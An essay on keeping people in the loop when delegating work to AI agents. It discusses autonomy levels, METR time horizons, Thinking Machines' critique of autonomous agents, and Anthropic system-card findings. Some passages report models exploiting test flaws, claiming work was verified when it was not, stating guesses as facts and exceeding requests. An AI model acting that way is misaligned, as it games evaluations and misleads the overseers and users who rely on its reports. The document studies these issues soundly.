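# Working with AI agents or handing work over to them: what is lost when people are pushed out of the loop

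## What it means to be in the loop

An AI agent is an AI model equipped with tools. While a chatbot only replies with text, an agent can also run code, browse websites, edit files and send messages, and it can take many such steps after a single instruction. People either guide an agent as it works or hand the task over and come back for the result. Handing over has become much more practical as models have improved, and some researchers and developers now object that agents leave people too little room to clarify, correct or interject. Whether they are right depends on what a person can contribute while the agent is working.

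### One task and one missing rule

Suppose the manager of a small clinic wants patients to book online. She writes a short paragraph asking an agent to build a booking page that shows the free appointments from the clinic's calendar and confirms each booking by email. She doesn't mention that the front desk holds the last two appointments of the morning for people who ring that day with something urgent. Every receptionist knows this rule, but it isn't written down, and the manager hasn't thought about it for years.

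Her request is underspecified, meaning it leaves out something the result depends on. An agent could use it to write a booking page with no errors, and by Friday patients with routine complaints would still have taken the appointments meant for urgent cases on Monday.

The manager works with the model only through a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, keeps its records and determines when it stops or receives input from a person. Mollick (2026), in *The twilight of the chatbots*, lists the harness among the things that distinguish agents from chatbots, and notes that a good one makes the same model more capable. The harness also limits how the manager can take part in the work. If it has no channel for questions, even a very capable model cannot send her one.

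A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a person's message and stopping. In hands-on use, which developers also call synchronous, turns are short. The manager looks at a first version of the page, asks for a change, and looks again. In delegation, or asynchronous use, she gives the agent the task, leaves, and returns to a finished tool, so one turn may contain the whole job. She is in the loop if she can affect the work while the agent is doing it, not only before or after.

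There are several ways to do that. The agent may ask her a question before going on (a clarification), or stop until she accepts or refuses an action (an approval prompt). While the agent is working, she may correct it or tell it she has changed her mind (an interruption). She may also review a half-finished version. Any of these could bring out the rule about urgent appointments, but a clarification helps only if the agent suspects that something is missing, and an interruption only if the manager happens to be watching.

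### Five roles for the user

Engineers graded how work was divided between people and machines long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that organisations build in-house, traces such grading back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. For agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), each named after the user's role. That paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement.

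At the lowest level, the clinic manager is an operator. She plans the work and the agent helps when asked. She decides that the page needs a calendar view, opens an editor and asks for the code to draw one. The agent leaves matters of preference to her. Since she lays out the morning's appointments herself, she will very probably stop at the last two.

As a collaborator, she shares the planning and the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it, and they divide the tasks. She might keep the scheduling rules and give the agent the page design and the emails. She sees its progress and can change anything it has made or take over at any point. Feng and colleagues expect communication to be most frequent at this level.

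As a consultant, she mostly answers the agent's questions about what she knows and prefers, while the agent plans and carries out the work. She can comment, pause it and request changes, but she may not be able to edit the work directly or take control. The result therefore depends heavily on how good the agent's questions are. She would explain the rule if asked "How do your receptionists allocate appointments?", but not if asked about the colour of the page.

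An approver hears from the agent only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, needs a password, or is about to do something consequential. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent working with a consultant asks what the user wants from a written report, while an agent working with an approver picks a format and asks for confirmation. The clinic manager might see a message that all appointments from 8:00 to 12:30 will open for booking, with a button to publish. The error is on her screen, but to catch it she has to notice that something is missing.

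Finally, as an observer, she has an activity log and an emergency off-switch. She can watch the agent open the urgent appointments to everyone, and she can shut down the whole job, but she has no way to tell the agent what is wrong.

Operators and collaborators work hands-on, approvers and observers delegate, and consultants may do either, depending on how often the agent consults them. These roles describe what a design lets people do, which may differ from what they actually do. An approver who accepts every request unread is an observer in practice, and Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem.

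Their main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Their example agent keeps the same model and tools at all five levels. A simple agent that processes calculations all day without supervision has much more autonomy than a highly capable one that must consult its user before each action. They do not think more autonomy makes an agent better. They think the risks of the observer level may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they allow for it where the agent works in a sealed environment or where the material is so complex that a person would introduce errors.

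Design and capability are harder to separate when measuring an agent's level. Feng and colleagues propose to test an agent first with no help, then with increasing user involvement until it passes a set threshold, and to assign its level according to how much help it needed. A stronger model needs less help, so this procedure measures capability as well as design. Developers can make the user an observer of a weak agent, but the agent will not get the booking page built, so the user's role is a real choice only once the agent could manage without the user.

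### What a time horizon measures

The usual yardstick for that ability is the time horizon, a measure published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent would succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the geometric mean of the successful attempts gives the human time. METR then runs a model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results, which has this form:

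P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the 50% horizon, so the chance of success is one half when t equals h. For an 80% chance, the task has to be shorter by a factor of 4 to the power 1/β. That factor can be large. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that takes its values from METR's data file, lists an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with horizons of about 17.4 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%. Someone deciding what to hand over without close review should use the 80% horizon.

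These hours measure how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs. If a freelance programmer new to the clinic would need six hours to build the booking page, it is a six-hour task, whether the agent takes twenty minutes or all night. METR estimates that agents typically work at several times the speed of humans on tasks they complete. Mollick cites a test by the research group Epoch in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked for 14 hours on a software package that would have taken human engineers between 2 and 17 weeks. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. The hours are still commonly misread as running time. Metavert itself introduces the measure as how long a system "can work independently on real-world tasks before requiring human intervention".

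Another limit matters more for the clinic: METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. METR compares its human testers to a new hire or a freelancer with little or no prior context, and points out that most real work draws on earlier conversations and tacit knowledge. The rule about urgent appointments is tacit knowledge. A long horizon is good evidence that an agent can build what the manager described, but no evidence that it would discover what she forgot to mention. This is part of why some critics call the horizon the wrong target.

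METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on the more open-ended tasks METR added. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which cites MIT Technology Review.

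The working week is best taken as a rough figure. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that often exploited flaws in the tests instead of solving the task. METR put its horizon at 11.3 hours when counting such runs as failures, 71 hours when discarding them and more than 270 hours when counting them as successes, and considered none of these figures robust. The trend is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tenfold increase in the horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,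 found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes of human time hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### How far work has moved from chat to delegation

In a talk recorded in AI Engineer's *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (2026), Lance Martin of Anthropic connects horizons to products. Around 2024, when horizons were 10 to 20 minutes, chat and autocomplete made sense because a person had to steer after every small piece of work. When horizons reached about an hour, coding agents appeared that ran on a developer's own machine, where the developer could easily step in. Martin recalls that early attempts at delegation in this period went badly because the agent soon hit an error and needed help. Longer horizons and the harness changed that. He now recommends having a separate checker compare each result with a stated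 goal and send the work back until it passes, so that nobody has to supply the corrections in between. In the clinic, the checker would have only the manager's written goal to check against.

Mollick describes the same change from the user's side, as a move from working together with chatbots to assigning work to agents. His evidence is *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and academic economists of the use of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. As of 11 June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens (the units of text a model generates) that OpenAI's own staff obtained from the two products. The share was 63.3% for outside organisations and 16.5% for individual customers. OpenAI's staff switched quickly, as their average worker had used Codex for less than 10% of their tokens through August 2025, according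 to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*.

Fewer than 1% of active individual users and 17.3% of organisational users had used Codex in the preceding 28 days. A small number of heavy users account for most of the volume. Codex generated 88.3% of the output tokens for all engineers in outside organisations combined, but only 26.8% for the average engineer. The average share for people in legal roles was 1.9%. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports a 108-fold rise since February in weekly Codex users in legal functions, which that low base helps explain.

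The tasks have grown as well. Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request from a small sample of individual Codex users. In December 2025, 2.1% of these users sent at least one request estimated to take a person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. The largest requests tend to come first. An opening message was more than twice as likely as the fourth to contain a request for over an hour's work. Apparently many people hand over a large piece of work and then refine it in smaller exchanges, combining delegation with hands-on use.

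The Next Web cautions that every statistic in the study comes from the company that sells the product. All six authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, two of them as paid contractors, and they say that OpenAI is not a typical workplace. The measure also has a weakness, because people can use an agent without leaving it to work alone. They can steer Codex message by message, and about 40% of Codex turns in the week before the count used no external tool.

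The number of agents a person runs at once is a better sign of delegation, because nobody can follow several closely. At OpenAI, 28.6% of users had five or more agents working at once at some point in that week, and 10.7% never had more than one. Outside the company, 67.4% of organisational users and 63.9% of individual users kept to one agent at a time.

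## The argument that today's agents leave people no room

Thinking Machines Lab, which the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded in February 2025, argues that people are leaving the loop because of how developers build agents. It makes this case in *Interaction Models*, a post from May 2026, and in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a statement of the company's purpose from July 2026.

The argument combines three claims. AI laboratories often treat autonomous work as a model's most important ability, so they do not design models and interfaces for people who want to stay in the loop. In most real work, people cannot state all their requirements at the start and walk away, and the result is better if they can clarify and give feedback along the way. People drop out "because the interface has no room for them", although the work still needs them.

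Thinking Machines objects to turn-taking in the interface. The model takes in nothing of what the clinic manager is doing while she types, and once it starts working, it receives nothing new until it finishes or she interrupts it. In July the company described this channel as "a small text box and a long wait". The agent building the booking page had one paragraph to go on, whereas a programmer working at a desk in the clinic might have overheard a receptionist giving a worried caller the 11:40 appointment, and asked about it.

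### How people check that they understand each other

Thinking Machines takes its account of good communication from psychology. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, define grounding as the process by which people establish that they have understood each other well enough for the purpose at hand. In one exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". Only her final answer shows them both that he has succeeded in asking his question. People look for positive signs that they have been understood, such as a nod, a fitting reply or continued attention, rather than just assuming it until something goes wrong.

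A manager who delegates a task to an agent gets her first good evidence of whether it understood her when the finished page arrives. If she works with the agent hands-on, she gets such evidence after each piece of work. People dictate an address over the telephone in a similar way, giving it in installments and waiting for the listener to repeat each one. Clark and Brennan note that mistakes tend to snowball, so speakers try to repair them quickly. If the agent takes "free appointments" to mean every empty slot in the calendar, it will also write the confirmation emails and reminders based on that reading.

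How easily people can do this depends on the medium, and Thinking Machines names three properties that help. The first is copresence, which Clark and Brennan define as sharing the same physical surroundings and Thinking Machines defines as being able to interact with the same things. If the manager and the agent both had the calendar open, she could point to 11:40 and object. Cotemporality (the company writes "contemporality") means one side receives a message at about the time the other produces it, so she would see the slots appear as the agent added them. Simultaneity means both sides can send and receive at once, so she could say "not those two" without waiting for the agent to stop.

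But Clark and Brennan list eight such properties, and two of the others favour writing. People can reread an email or a letter (reviewability) and revise it before sending it (revisability), which they cannot do with speech. Clark and Brennan also do not rank live conversation above the other media. They expect people to choose whatever takes the least joint effort, and that effort varies with the purpose and the medium. A ten-second pause is awkward on the telephone, but a reply to an email can wait until the next day. Someone who wants a booking page by Monday may be happy with an exchange closer to email.

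Their account does support the company on how much effort repairs take. When messages aren't exchanged live, corrections by the other party take a great deal of effort, so people revise more carefully before sending and try to do more in each turn. That fits OpenAI's usage data, where the opening message tends to contain the largest request.

Grounding also covers only whether people have understood what someone said. The clinic manager said nothing about urgent appointments. The agent could repeat her whole request correctly in a live spoken conversation, and both sides would be satisfied. A live channel would help only if something in it, such as seeing the 11:40 slot turn green, reminded her of the rule.

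### Knowledge that never reaches the brief

Thinking Machines cites three writers on practical knowledge to explain why people leave such things out. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place" and is scattered among the people on the spot. In the clinic, one example is that a doctor is running forty minutes late today. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), wrote about what people know but cannot put into words. A receptionist may be able to tell from a caller's voice that a stomach ache can't wait, but not explain how. The political scientist James C. Scott used the Greek word metis for the practical sense that people gain from experience and use where the uncertainties are too great for calculation. An example is the receptionists' feeling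 that two held appointments are enough on most mornings, but not after a public holiday.

The missing rule is simpler than any of these examples. It fits into a sentence, and anyone at the front desk could have supplied it. The argument from tacit knowledge therefore covers two problems, things that nobody has mentioned and things that nobody can spell out. A fuller brief can solve the first, but conversation doesn't automatically solve the second, since a receptionist who can't explain her judgement in writing can't explain it aloud either. She may still see at once that a draft schedule won't work. A personal note by jonminton, *The Hayekian knowledge problem is epistemic, not computational*, makes the related point that much of this knowledge only comes out in action. If so, a person needs something to react to while it is still easy to change, which is a better reason for taking part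 during the work than the speed of live conversation.

Thinking Machines draws the broader conclusion that, because productive knowledge is spread across shops, kitchens and factories, AI should be spread out too, with each organisation shaping its own. One of its examples is Toyota, which in 2014 brought expert craftsmen back onto its automated production lines so that they would develop the knowledge needed to teach the machines. The argument stays close to Hayek's, which was about who should make decisions. It gives less support to any particular interface, because an organisation could keep control of its own models and still delegate every task to them.

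Thinking Machines also says its argument doesn't apply to all work. The strongest chess programs learned entirely by playing against themselves, and AI models are solving long-standing mathematical problems on their own. The company says this is possible because the goal is fixed and people can state it, and because no relevant knowledge is hidden, since everyone can see the board and the rules. It adds that machines should do whatever they can do reliably by themselves.

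This concession is more useful than a general preference for collaboration, because anyone can apply it to each part of a job. Sending a confirmation email when a patient books has a fixed goal and requires no hidden information, so the manager loses little by leaving it to the agent. Deciding which appointments patients may book has no fixed goal and does require hidden information. Most jobs probably contain both kinds of work, but the parts that depend on hidden information are, by their nature, hard to spot in advance.

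### The quarrel with the time horizon

Thinking Machines objects to the time horizon, the field's common measure, for a similar reason. It argues that the measure captures only what AI can do by itself, and that laboratories optimising for it will get models that work well alone. A model would score no higher for asking the clinic manager one good question.

METR largely agrees about what the time horizon leaves out. In a METR note from January 2026, one of the measure's main authors writes that none of its tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person. If a model reached a horizon of three years, nobody could therefore say whether it would match a human who received ordinary feedback from a manager or one who worked alone. The author also warns against treating the horizon as the maximum length of task that people can safely delegate, since some work is worth automating only at success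 rates above 98%. Halving how often a person has to step in may also save less labour than it seems, because the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated. These points limit how the horizon should be interpreted, but METR designed it to track capability over time, and a measure can do that well without being a sensible target.

The obvious alternative is to test people and models together. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt proposes "centaur evaluations", which would score their joint result. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, evaluators could open existing benchmarks to human participants or build new tasks around interaction. New tasks would be closer to real work but harder to set up. The lab was still preparing its own versions.

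Thinking Machines offers fairly thin support for the claim that laboratories put autonomy first. It cites *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, and a passage from a competitor's system card about users who found a model too slow in hands-on use. METR sells no models, so its paper is weak evidence of what developers train for. OpenAI's charter is much stronger evidence, because it gives the company's goal as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mollick quotes the charter in *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, a June 2026 post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, and writes that back-and-forth with a chatbot was never the long-term plan.

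*Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026), from Thinking Machines, goes too far in describing current agents as optimised for long tasks "without incorporating human feedback". According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, OpenAI's developers found that users of thirty-minute sessions often couldn't specify complex tasks precisely in advance, so the developers had the agent propose a plan for approval before starting. A competitor with good reason to promote delegation therefore ran into the same problem and dealt with it without a new kind of model.

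Thinking Machines also pursues autonomy in its own products. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), its November announcement of a new model, advertises better agentic coding and knowledge work. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the model scored 46% on AutomationBench-AA, a test of agentic tasks, up from 5% for its predecessor. This isn't hypocritical, because a useful collaborator also has to be good at the work. But it suggests that training for autonomy doesn't have to push people out.

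### Could a better brief or the organisation's files do the job?

The claim that people can't specify work fully in advance has some independent support. In March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. These changes met the written requirements, but the maintainers wanted something more.

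That leaves open whether someone has to be present to supply the rest. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an attempt to work without such a person. Over five months, an OpenAI team that grew from three engineers to seven built a software product of about a million lines of code, none of it written by hand. Lopopolo attributes the slow early progress to the agent's underspecified environment. Anything the agent could not look up during a run, such as an agreement reached in a chat thread, "effectively doesn't exist" for it, so the engineers put what they knew into files.

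One long manual failed because it left less room for the task, the agent could not tell which instructions mattered, and the text soon went out of date. The team replaced it with a guide of about 100 lines that pointed to a larger set of documents, and had programs check that the documents stayed current. When a reviewer objected or a user reported a fault, the team recorded the lesson as documentation or as an automatic check. Single runs then often lasted more than six hours.

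This is the best answer to Thinking Machines in the published accounts, and much of it would apply to the clinic. If the manager adds the rule about urgent appointments to a file after the first bad Monday, no later agent needs to ask. But the team had unusual advantages. It started with an empty project, so there were no old customs for the agent to miss, and its members were expert enough to work out what was lacking whenever a run failed. Lopopolo warns that others should not expect the same results without a similar investment. People also kept contributing knowledge throughout the five months, though between runs rather than during them. That works where mistakes are easy to correct, but a mistake in the clinic's calendar may leave a sick patient without an appointment.

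An agent could also find some of the missing knowledge for itself. Mestci (2026), in *Four minutes after midnight, Codex said the page was live*, reports a talk by Dominik Kundel on how coding with Codex had changed at OpenAI. People often give an agent a vague instruction and expect it to fill the gaps, which Kundel compared to hiring someone and leaving them to work everything out alone. His own short prompt succeeded because the agent could investigate. Given two years of the clinic's calendar, an agent might notice that the last two appointments of the morning always fill on the day itself. It might equally conclude that the clinic holds them back or that they are unpopular and would benefit from online booking. Someone at the front desk knows the reason, which the calendar doesn't record.

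Economists have had a larger-scale version of this dispute. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI can codify previously tacit local knowledge and process far more of it. Goldfarb explains in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that, in the model they use, headquarters can then use local people's knowledge without leaving decisions to them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms and less autonomy for local managers, and find the early evidence largely consistent with this. They also discuss conditions that still favour decentralised decisions.

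Defenders of Hayek reply that he was concerned with the kind of knowledge, not its quantity. In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, Acemoglu (2023) recalls Hayek's remark that such knowledge cannot by its nature enter into statistics, which implies that even an all-powerful language model could not cope with it. The newsletter essay *Context Engineering* by cpwalker gives the example of a factory foreman who knows which machine is about to fail. Some of his knowledge can become data, since sensors may pick up the vibration he has learned to hear, but they would not pick up why he lets one machine run to failure and stops another.

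Thinking Machines says that a database cannot hold the know-how of a shopkeeper or a chef, yet it makes its money from Tinker, a tool for training models on an organisation's own knowledge. Ghaffary (2026), in *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*, names the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates as a customer that uses Tinker to improve AI on financial tasks. The company answers that customers can keep adapting their models as their knowledge changes. That is reasonable, but it implies that an organisation can transfer part of its expertise to a model, and that people need to return from time to time more than they need to be constantly present.

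### Do people leave because they want to?

Thinking Machines gives no data on why people drop out, and some clearly choose to. Lopopolo's team let the agent run while its members slept, and considered human time and attention its only truly scarce resource. The clinic manager may delegate the booking page because she has a staff rota to finish, and a conversation with the agent would take up the afternoon she hoped to save. Better interfaces can't remove that reason for leaving, but they could let her return for two minutes without reading through everything the agent has done.

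Mollick prefers another explanation, that people do less because more capable models leave less for them to do. In his June post on "the end of co-intelligence", he says cooperative prompting, in which users added their own knowledge and scepticism as they went, belonged to the age of chatbots. Another post that month in One Useful Thing describes what replaced it. He asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for a map showing how far a traveller can get from various cities in a given time. The model set other agents to work, looked up more than 2,200 flights and made hundreds of small decisions without consulting him. "I no longer steer; I commission," he writes. He considers the possibility that interfaces haven't caught up and that people will regain ways to steer the work while it is under way, but he thinks this less likely.

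Mollick's examples only partly support his argument. Travel times are mostly public facts, so by Thinking Machines' test the map needed little from him. Still, he noticed that the model had only estimated the times for remote places such as Greenland, and he told it to find the real ones. In a second project, Fable worked for nine and a half hours on software for comparing human and AI judgements of research data. Mollick, who knows the field, spotted errors and omissions, some of which came from the design he had requested. He had much less work to do, but it required expertise. He also doesn't claim that people have no place left. He wrote every chapter draft of his new book himself, and expects to keep reconsidering when to refuse AI's help and when to hand work over entirely.

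In *The declining potential for agency with LLMs*, Carrigan accepts Mollick's description but sees the change as a loss of agency. He thinks people can no longer direct the newest models in the sustained way they could direct those of 2025. He also says the "burden of articulation" has become lighter, meaning that users have to spell out less of what they want. This is convenient when the model guesses well, but spelling out a request is also how people discover what they have forgotten. A manager who had to list the bookable hours one by one would probably have remembered the urgent appointments.

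All three explanations can be true of the same person. The manager may have no easy way to step in, prefer to be elsewhere, and rarely be needed, and the booking page would still go wrong. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to give people a convenient way to intervene, then record how often they use it and whether the results improve. Neither Thinking Machines nor Mollick reports such a test.

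Both also had something to sell. Mollick's post on the end of co-intelligence announced a book about working with AI that is sometimes better than its user. Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion by the time it released its first model. It is developing interaction models, which continuously take in speech, video and text and respond in real time, as the remedy for the interface it criticises. Of its three claims, the one that blames the interface helps its business most and has the least evidence. The company treats part of the remedy as unfinished, though, and offers grants of $100,000 each, plus $25,000 in credit for Tinker, for research on how people can follow a long-running agent in real time and steer it while it works.

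## Waiting for the model: the evidence on hands-on use

The competitor's system card that Thinking Machines cites is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, behaviour and risks. This one includes a short account of what it was like to program with the model, Anthropic's strongest at the time. In it, Anthropic concedes that the model's benefits were uncertain when people used it hands-on.

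### What Anthropic's testers reported

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale because of its hacking ability and offered it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Since the public could not judge the model for itself, Anthropic added an experimental section of impressions, mostly from its own staff. Early testers said they could "set and forget" tasks lasting many hours for the first time. They gave the model an engineering objective and a way to verify progress, and it investigated, wrote the code, tested it and reported the results. One tester found that the model had got its tools running on an unsupported system by downloading and patching a program built for a different system.

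Anthropic found the model's benefits "less clear" in hands-on use. Some users thought it was too slow and got less value from it. Harnesses designed for long unattended runs brought out more of its coding ability.

The work left to people had changed too. Reviewers found far fewer of the easy errors that are usually most common in AI-written code, but the remaining mistakes could be subtler and take longer to find. Occasionally the model did more than anyone had asked, or changed existing behaviour in a way that wasn't obvious. Several engineers said the bottleneck was now their own ability to check the model's work and steer agents, rather than the model itself. The model's writing made this harder. It was sometimes dense and terse, as if the reader already knew the context, and its code comments tended to mention details that a reader wouldn't have. Anthropic found that instructions in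 the prompt could correct these writing problems.

Another part of the card gives an example of such checking. A user asked for a tutorial on adapting optimisations for graphics chips to a different kind of chip, and the model produced a long document with interactive figures. The user caught four factual errors during the session and kept finding errors after asking twice for a fact-check. A requested "triple-check" turned up four more bugs, including a function the model had invented. Anthropic picked this case from internal complaints, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. Still, someone who had delegated the tutorial would have received a polished document containing all of them.

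### Why a stronger model can take longer

An example with invented numbers can reconcile the enthusiasm for long tasks with the complaints about speed. Suppose the clinic manager stays at her desk and improves the booking page in rounds. In each round she waits for the agent, then spends three minutes reading the result and writing her next request. An older model needs six rounds and works for two minutes in each. A stronger model makes better use of each request, so it needs only three rounds, but it works for ten minutes in each.

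| | Older model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 6 | 3 |
| Agent's time per round | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Manager's time per round | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Total waiting | 12 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Manager's own labour | 18 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Total hands-on time | 30 minutes | 39 minutes |

A session of n rounds, each with a wait of w minutes and p minutes of the person's own work, takes n(w + p) minutes, of which np are labour. The stronger model halves the manager's labour but keeps her at her desk nine minutes longer. Her session would match the 30 minutes it took with the older model only if each wait fell to seven minutes.

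The result changes if she works on her staff rota during the waits. If switching to the rota and back to the booking page takes two minutes a round, the stronger model takes up 15 minutes of her day, although the page isn't finished any sooner. The older model's two-minute waits would be too short for this, because switching would use up the whole wait. A person who delegates can therefore find the stronger model a great improvement, while a colleague who watches it work finds it worse.

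The saving in labour depends on how long each result takes to check. If mistakes are subtler and the manager spends six minutes checking each round instead of three, her labour rises to 18 minutes, the same as with the older model, and hands-on use takes 48 minutes.

### What the testers' impressions leave open

The arithmetic shows only that waiting could explain the complaints. Anthropic doesn't report how many people tested the model hands-on, how many of them found it slow, or how long they waited. An outside evaluation found that the model falsely claimed success and failed to verify its work significantly less often than Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks. But Anthropic doesn't compare how long hands-on work took with each model, or how the same task went when done hands-on and when delegated. The observations are about software engineering and come mainly from people who work for Anthropic,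 with some evaluation by outsiders. Anthropic describes the impressions as illustrative and warns that they might not hold in other settings.

People may also have kept small, familiar jobs for hands-on use and delegated the large ones. If an earlier model already did the small jobs well, a stronger one had little room to improve, and its benefits in hands-on use would look unclear even if it answered instantly.

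The distinction between a slow model and a poor collaborator matters for Thinking Machines. Faster chips would solve much of the problem if the model was only slow, but not if training for autonomous work had made it worse at working with people. The model's terse writing suggests the training is at fault, since a model that writes as if its reader already has the context will skip much of the checking for mutual understanding that Clark and Brennan described.

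But the same card includes praise for the model as a collaborator. Anthropic let Mythos Preview read staff discussions about itself and summarize the patterns it found. According to the summary, people often called it a thinking partner that questioned how they framed ideas, and researchers could brainstorm with it as with a colleague. One copy of the model wrote that it seemed to understand its own mind better than its predecessors had, but to have "a thinner model of yours". Anthropic cautions that the model tends to make such accounts too neat. A better test would give the same people the same model at several speeds. If the benefits returned once the waits shrank to a few seconds, the model's way of collaborating was probably not the main problem.

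"Set and forget" also had limits. In a survey of 18 Anthropic staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. The weaknesses respondents named included managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking its own work. Engineers responsible for keeping systems running said they could not leave it to handle faults in live systems alone, because it often mistook correlation for causation and stuck with its explanation when another fitted better. It did much better when an ambiguous task had a clearly defined outcome. When a team in London had to get a model running in an environment its engineers didn't know, Mythos Preview worked through the errors one at a time, using the documentation and traces of earlier changes. That fits Thinking Machines' own view of what machines can do alone, because the goal was fixed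 and Mythos Preview could find the missing information.

### What happened to the finding

Anthropic's later cards for Claude Opus 4.8 (May), Claude Fable 5 (June), Claude Opus 5 (July) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) have no impressions section. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the November card for Mythos 5.2 part by part, concentrating on what is new, and its outline has no such section either. Dropping the section doesn't reverse the finding. The most likely reason for the change is that Anthropic wrote the impressions for a model the public couldn't use, and it put Fable 5 on general sale two months later.

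The later cards do contain evidence of what people contribute when they use the model themselves. For the Fable 5 card, Anthropic used Claude to search 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version for problems. In 41, the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one of these cases, it told a user that a revenue report was "verified end-to-end" after checking only parts of it. The user ran the report at once, and it failed.

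In a more serious case, the model monitoring a new software release reported it as healthy. It had looked for one type of error while 77,000 errors of another type accumulated. The user kept questioning its account of the incident, and the model eventually acknowledged that the user's doubts had exposed a real problem for the third time in the review.

Anthropic chose these examples partly for their severity, but it also described sessions of roughly median value. In one, an engineer had the model translate safety tests into six languages. The work largely succeeded, but the model presented its code as verified when parts of it had changed since the last run, and the engineer had to push it to run the final version. Someone who had delegated the job might have caught this in review, or might have trusted the model's claim. Anthropic did not compare delegated work with hands-on work, so the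 sessions show only that people who stayed involved still caught errors.

Fable 5.1 still had similar faults, although Anthropic considers its weaknesses more modest than those of some earlier models. It often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, or ignored important instructions.

The nearest thing to a reversal came in November, when Anthropic announced two new models. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that testers found them clearer than earlier Fable and Mythos models, and that they generate output up to 30% faster than version 5.1. This addresses both complaints about Mythos Preview, the dense writing and the waiting. But even a 30% gain in speed would shorten the manager's ten-minute wait only to about 7.7 minutes, so her session would still take 32 minutes. The other signs are weaker. In its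 public model summaries, Anthropic (2026) reports that early testers of Opus 5.5 saw large gains on their most complex work, which is also where delegation can help most.

### Timed trials of developers

People's impressions of how fast they work are a poor substitute for measuring it. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 and that Joel Becker and colleagues reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. When they could, most worked hands-on in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

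In a 2025 METR study, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing requests, waiting for output, reviewing it and doing nothing. They accepted fewer than half of the assistant's suggestions. Waiting therefore accounted for only part of the added time. METR also thought it likely that the developers' own expertise left the tools little to add, and that the tools lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of their projects, a difficulty the clinic manager also faced.

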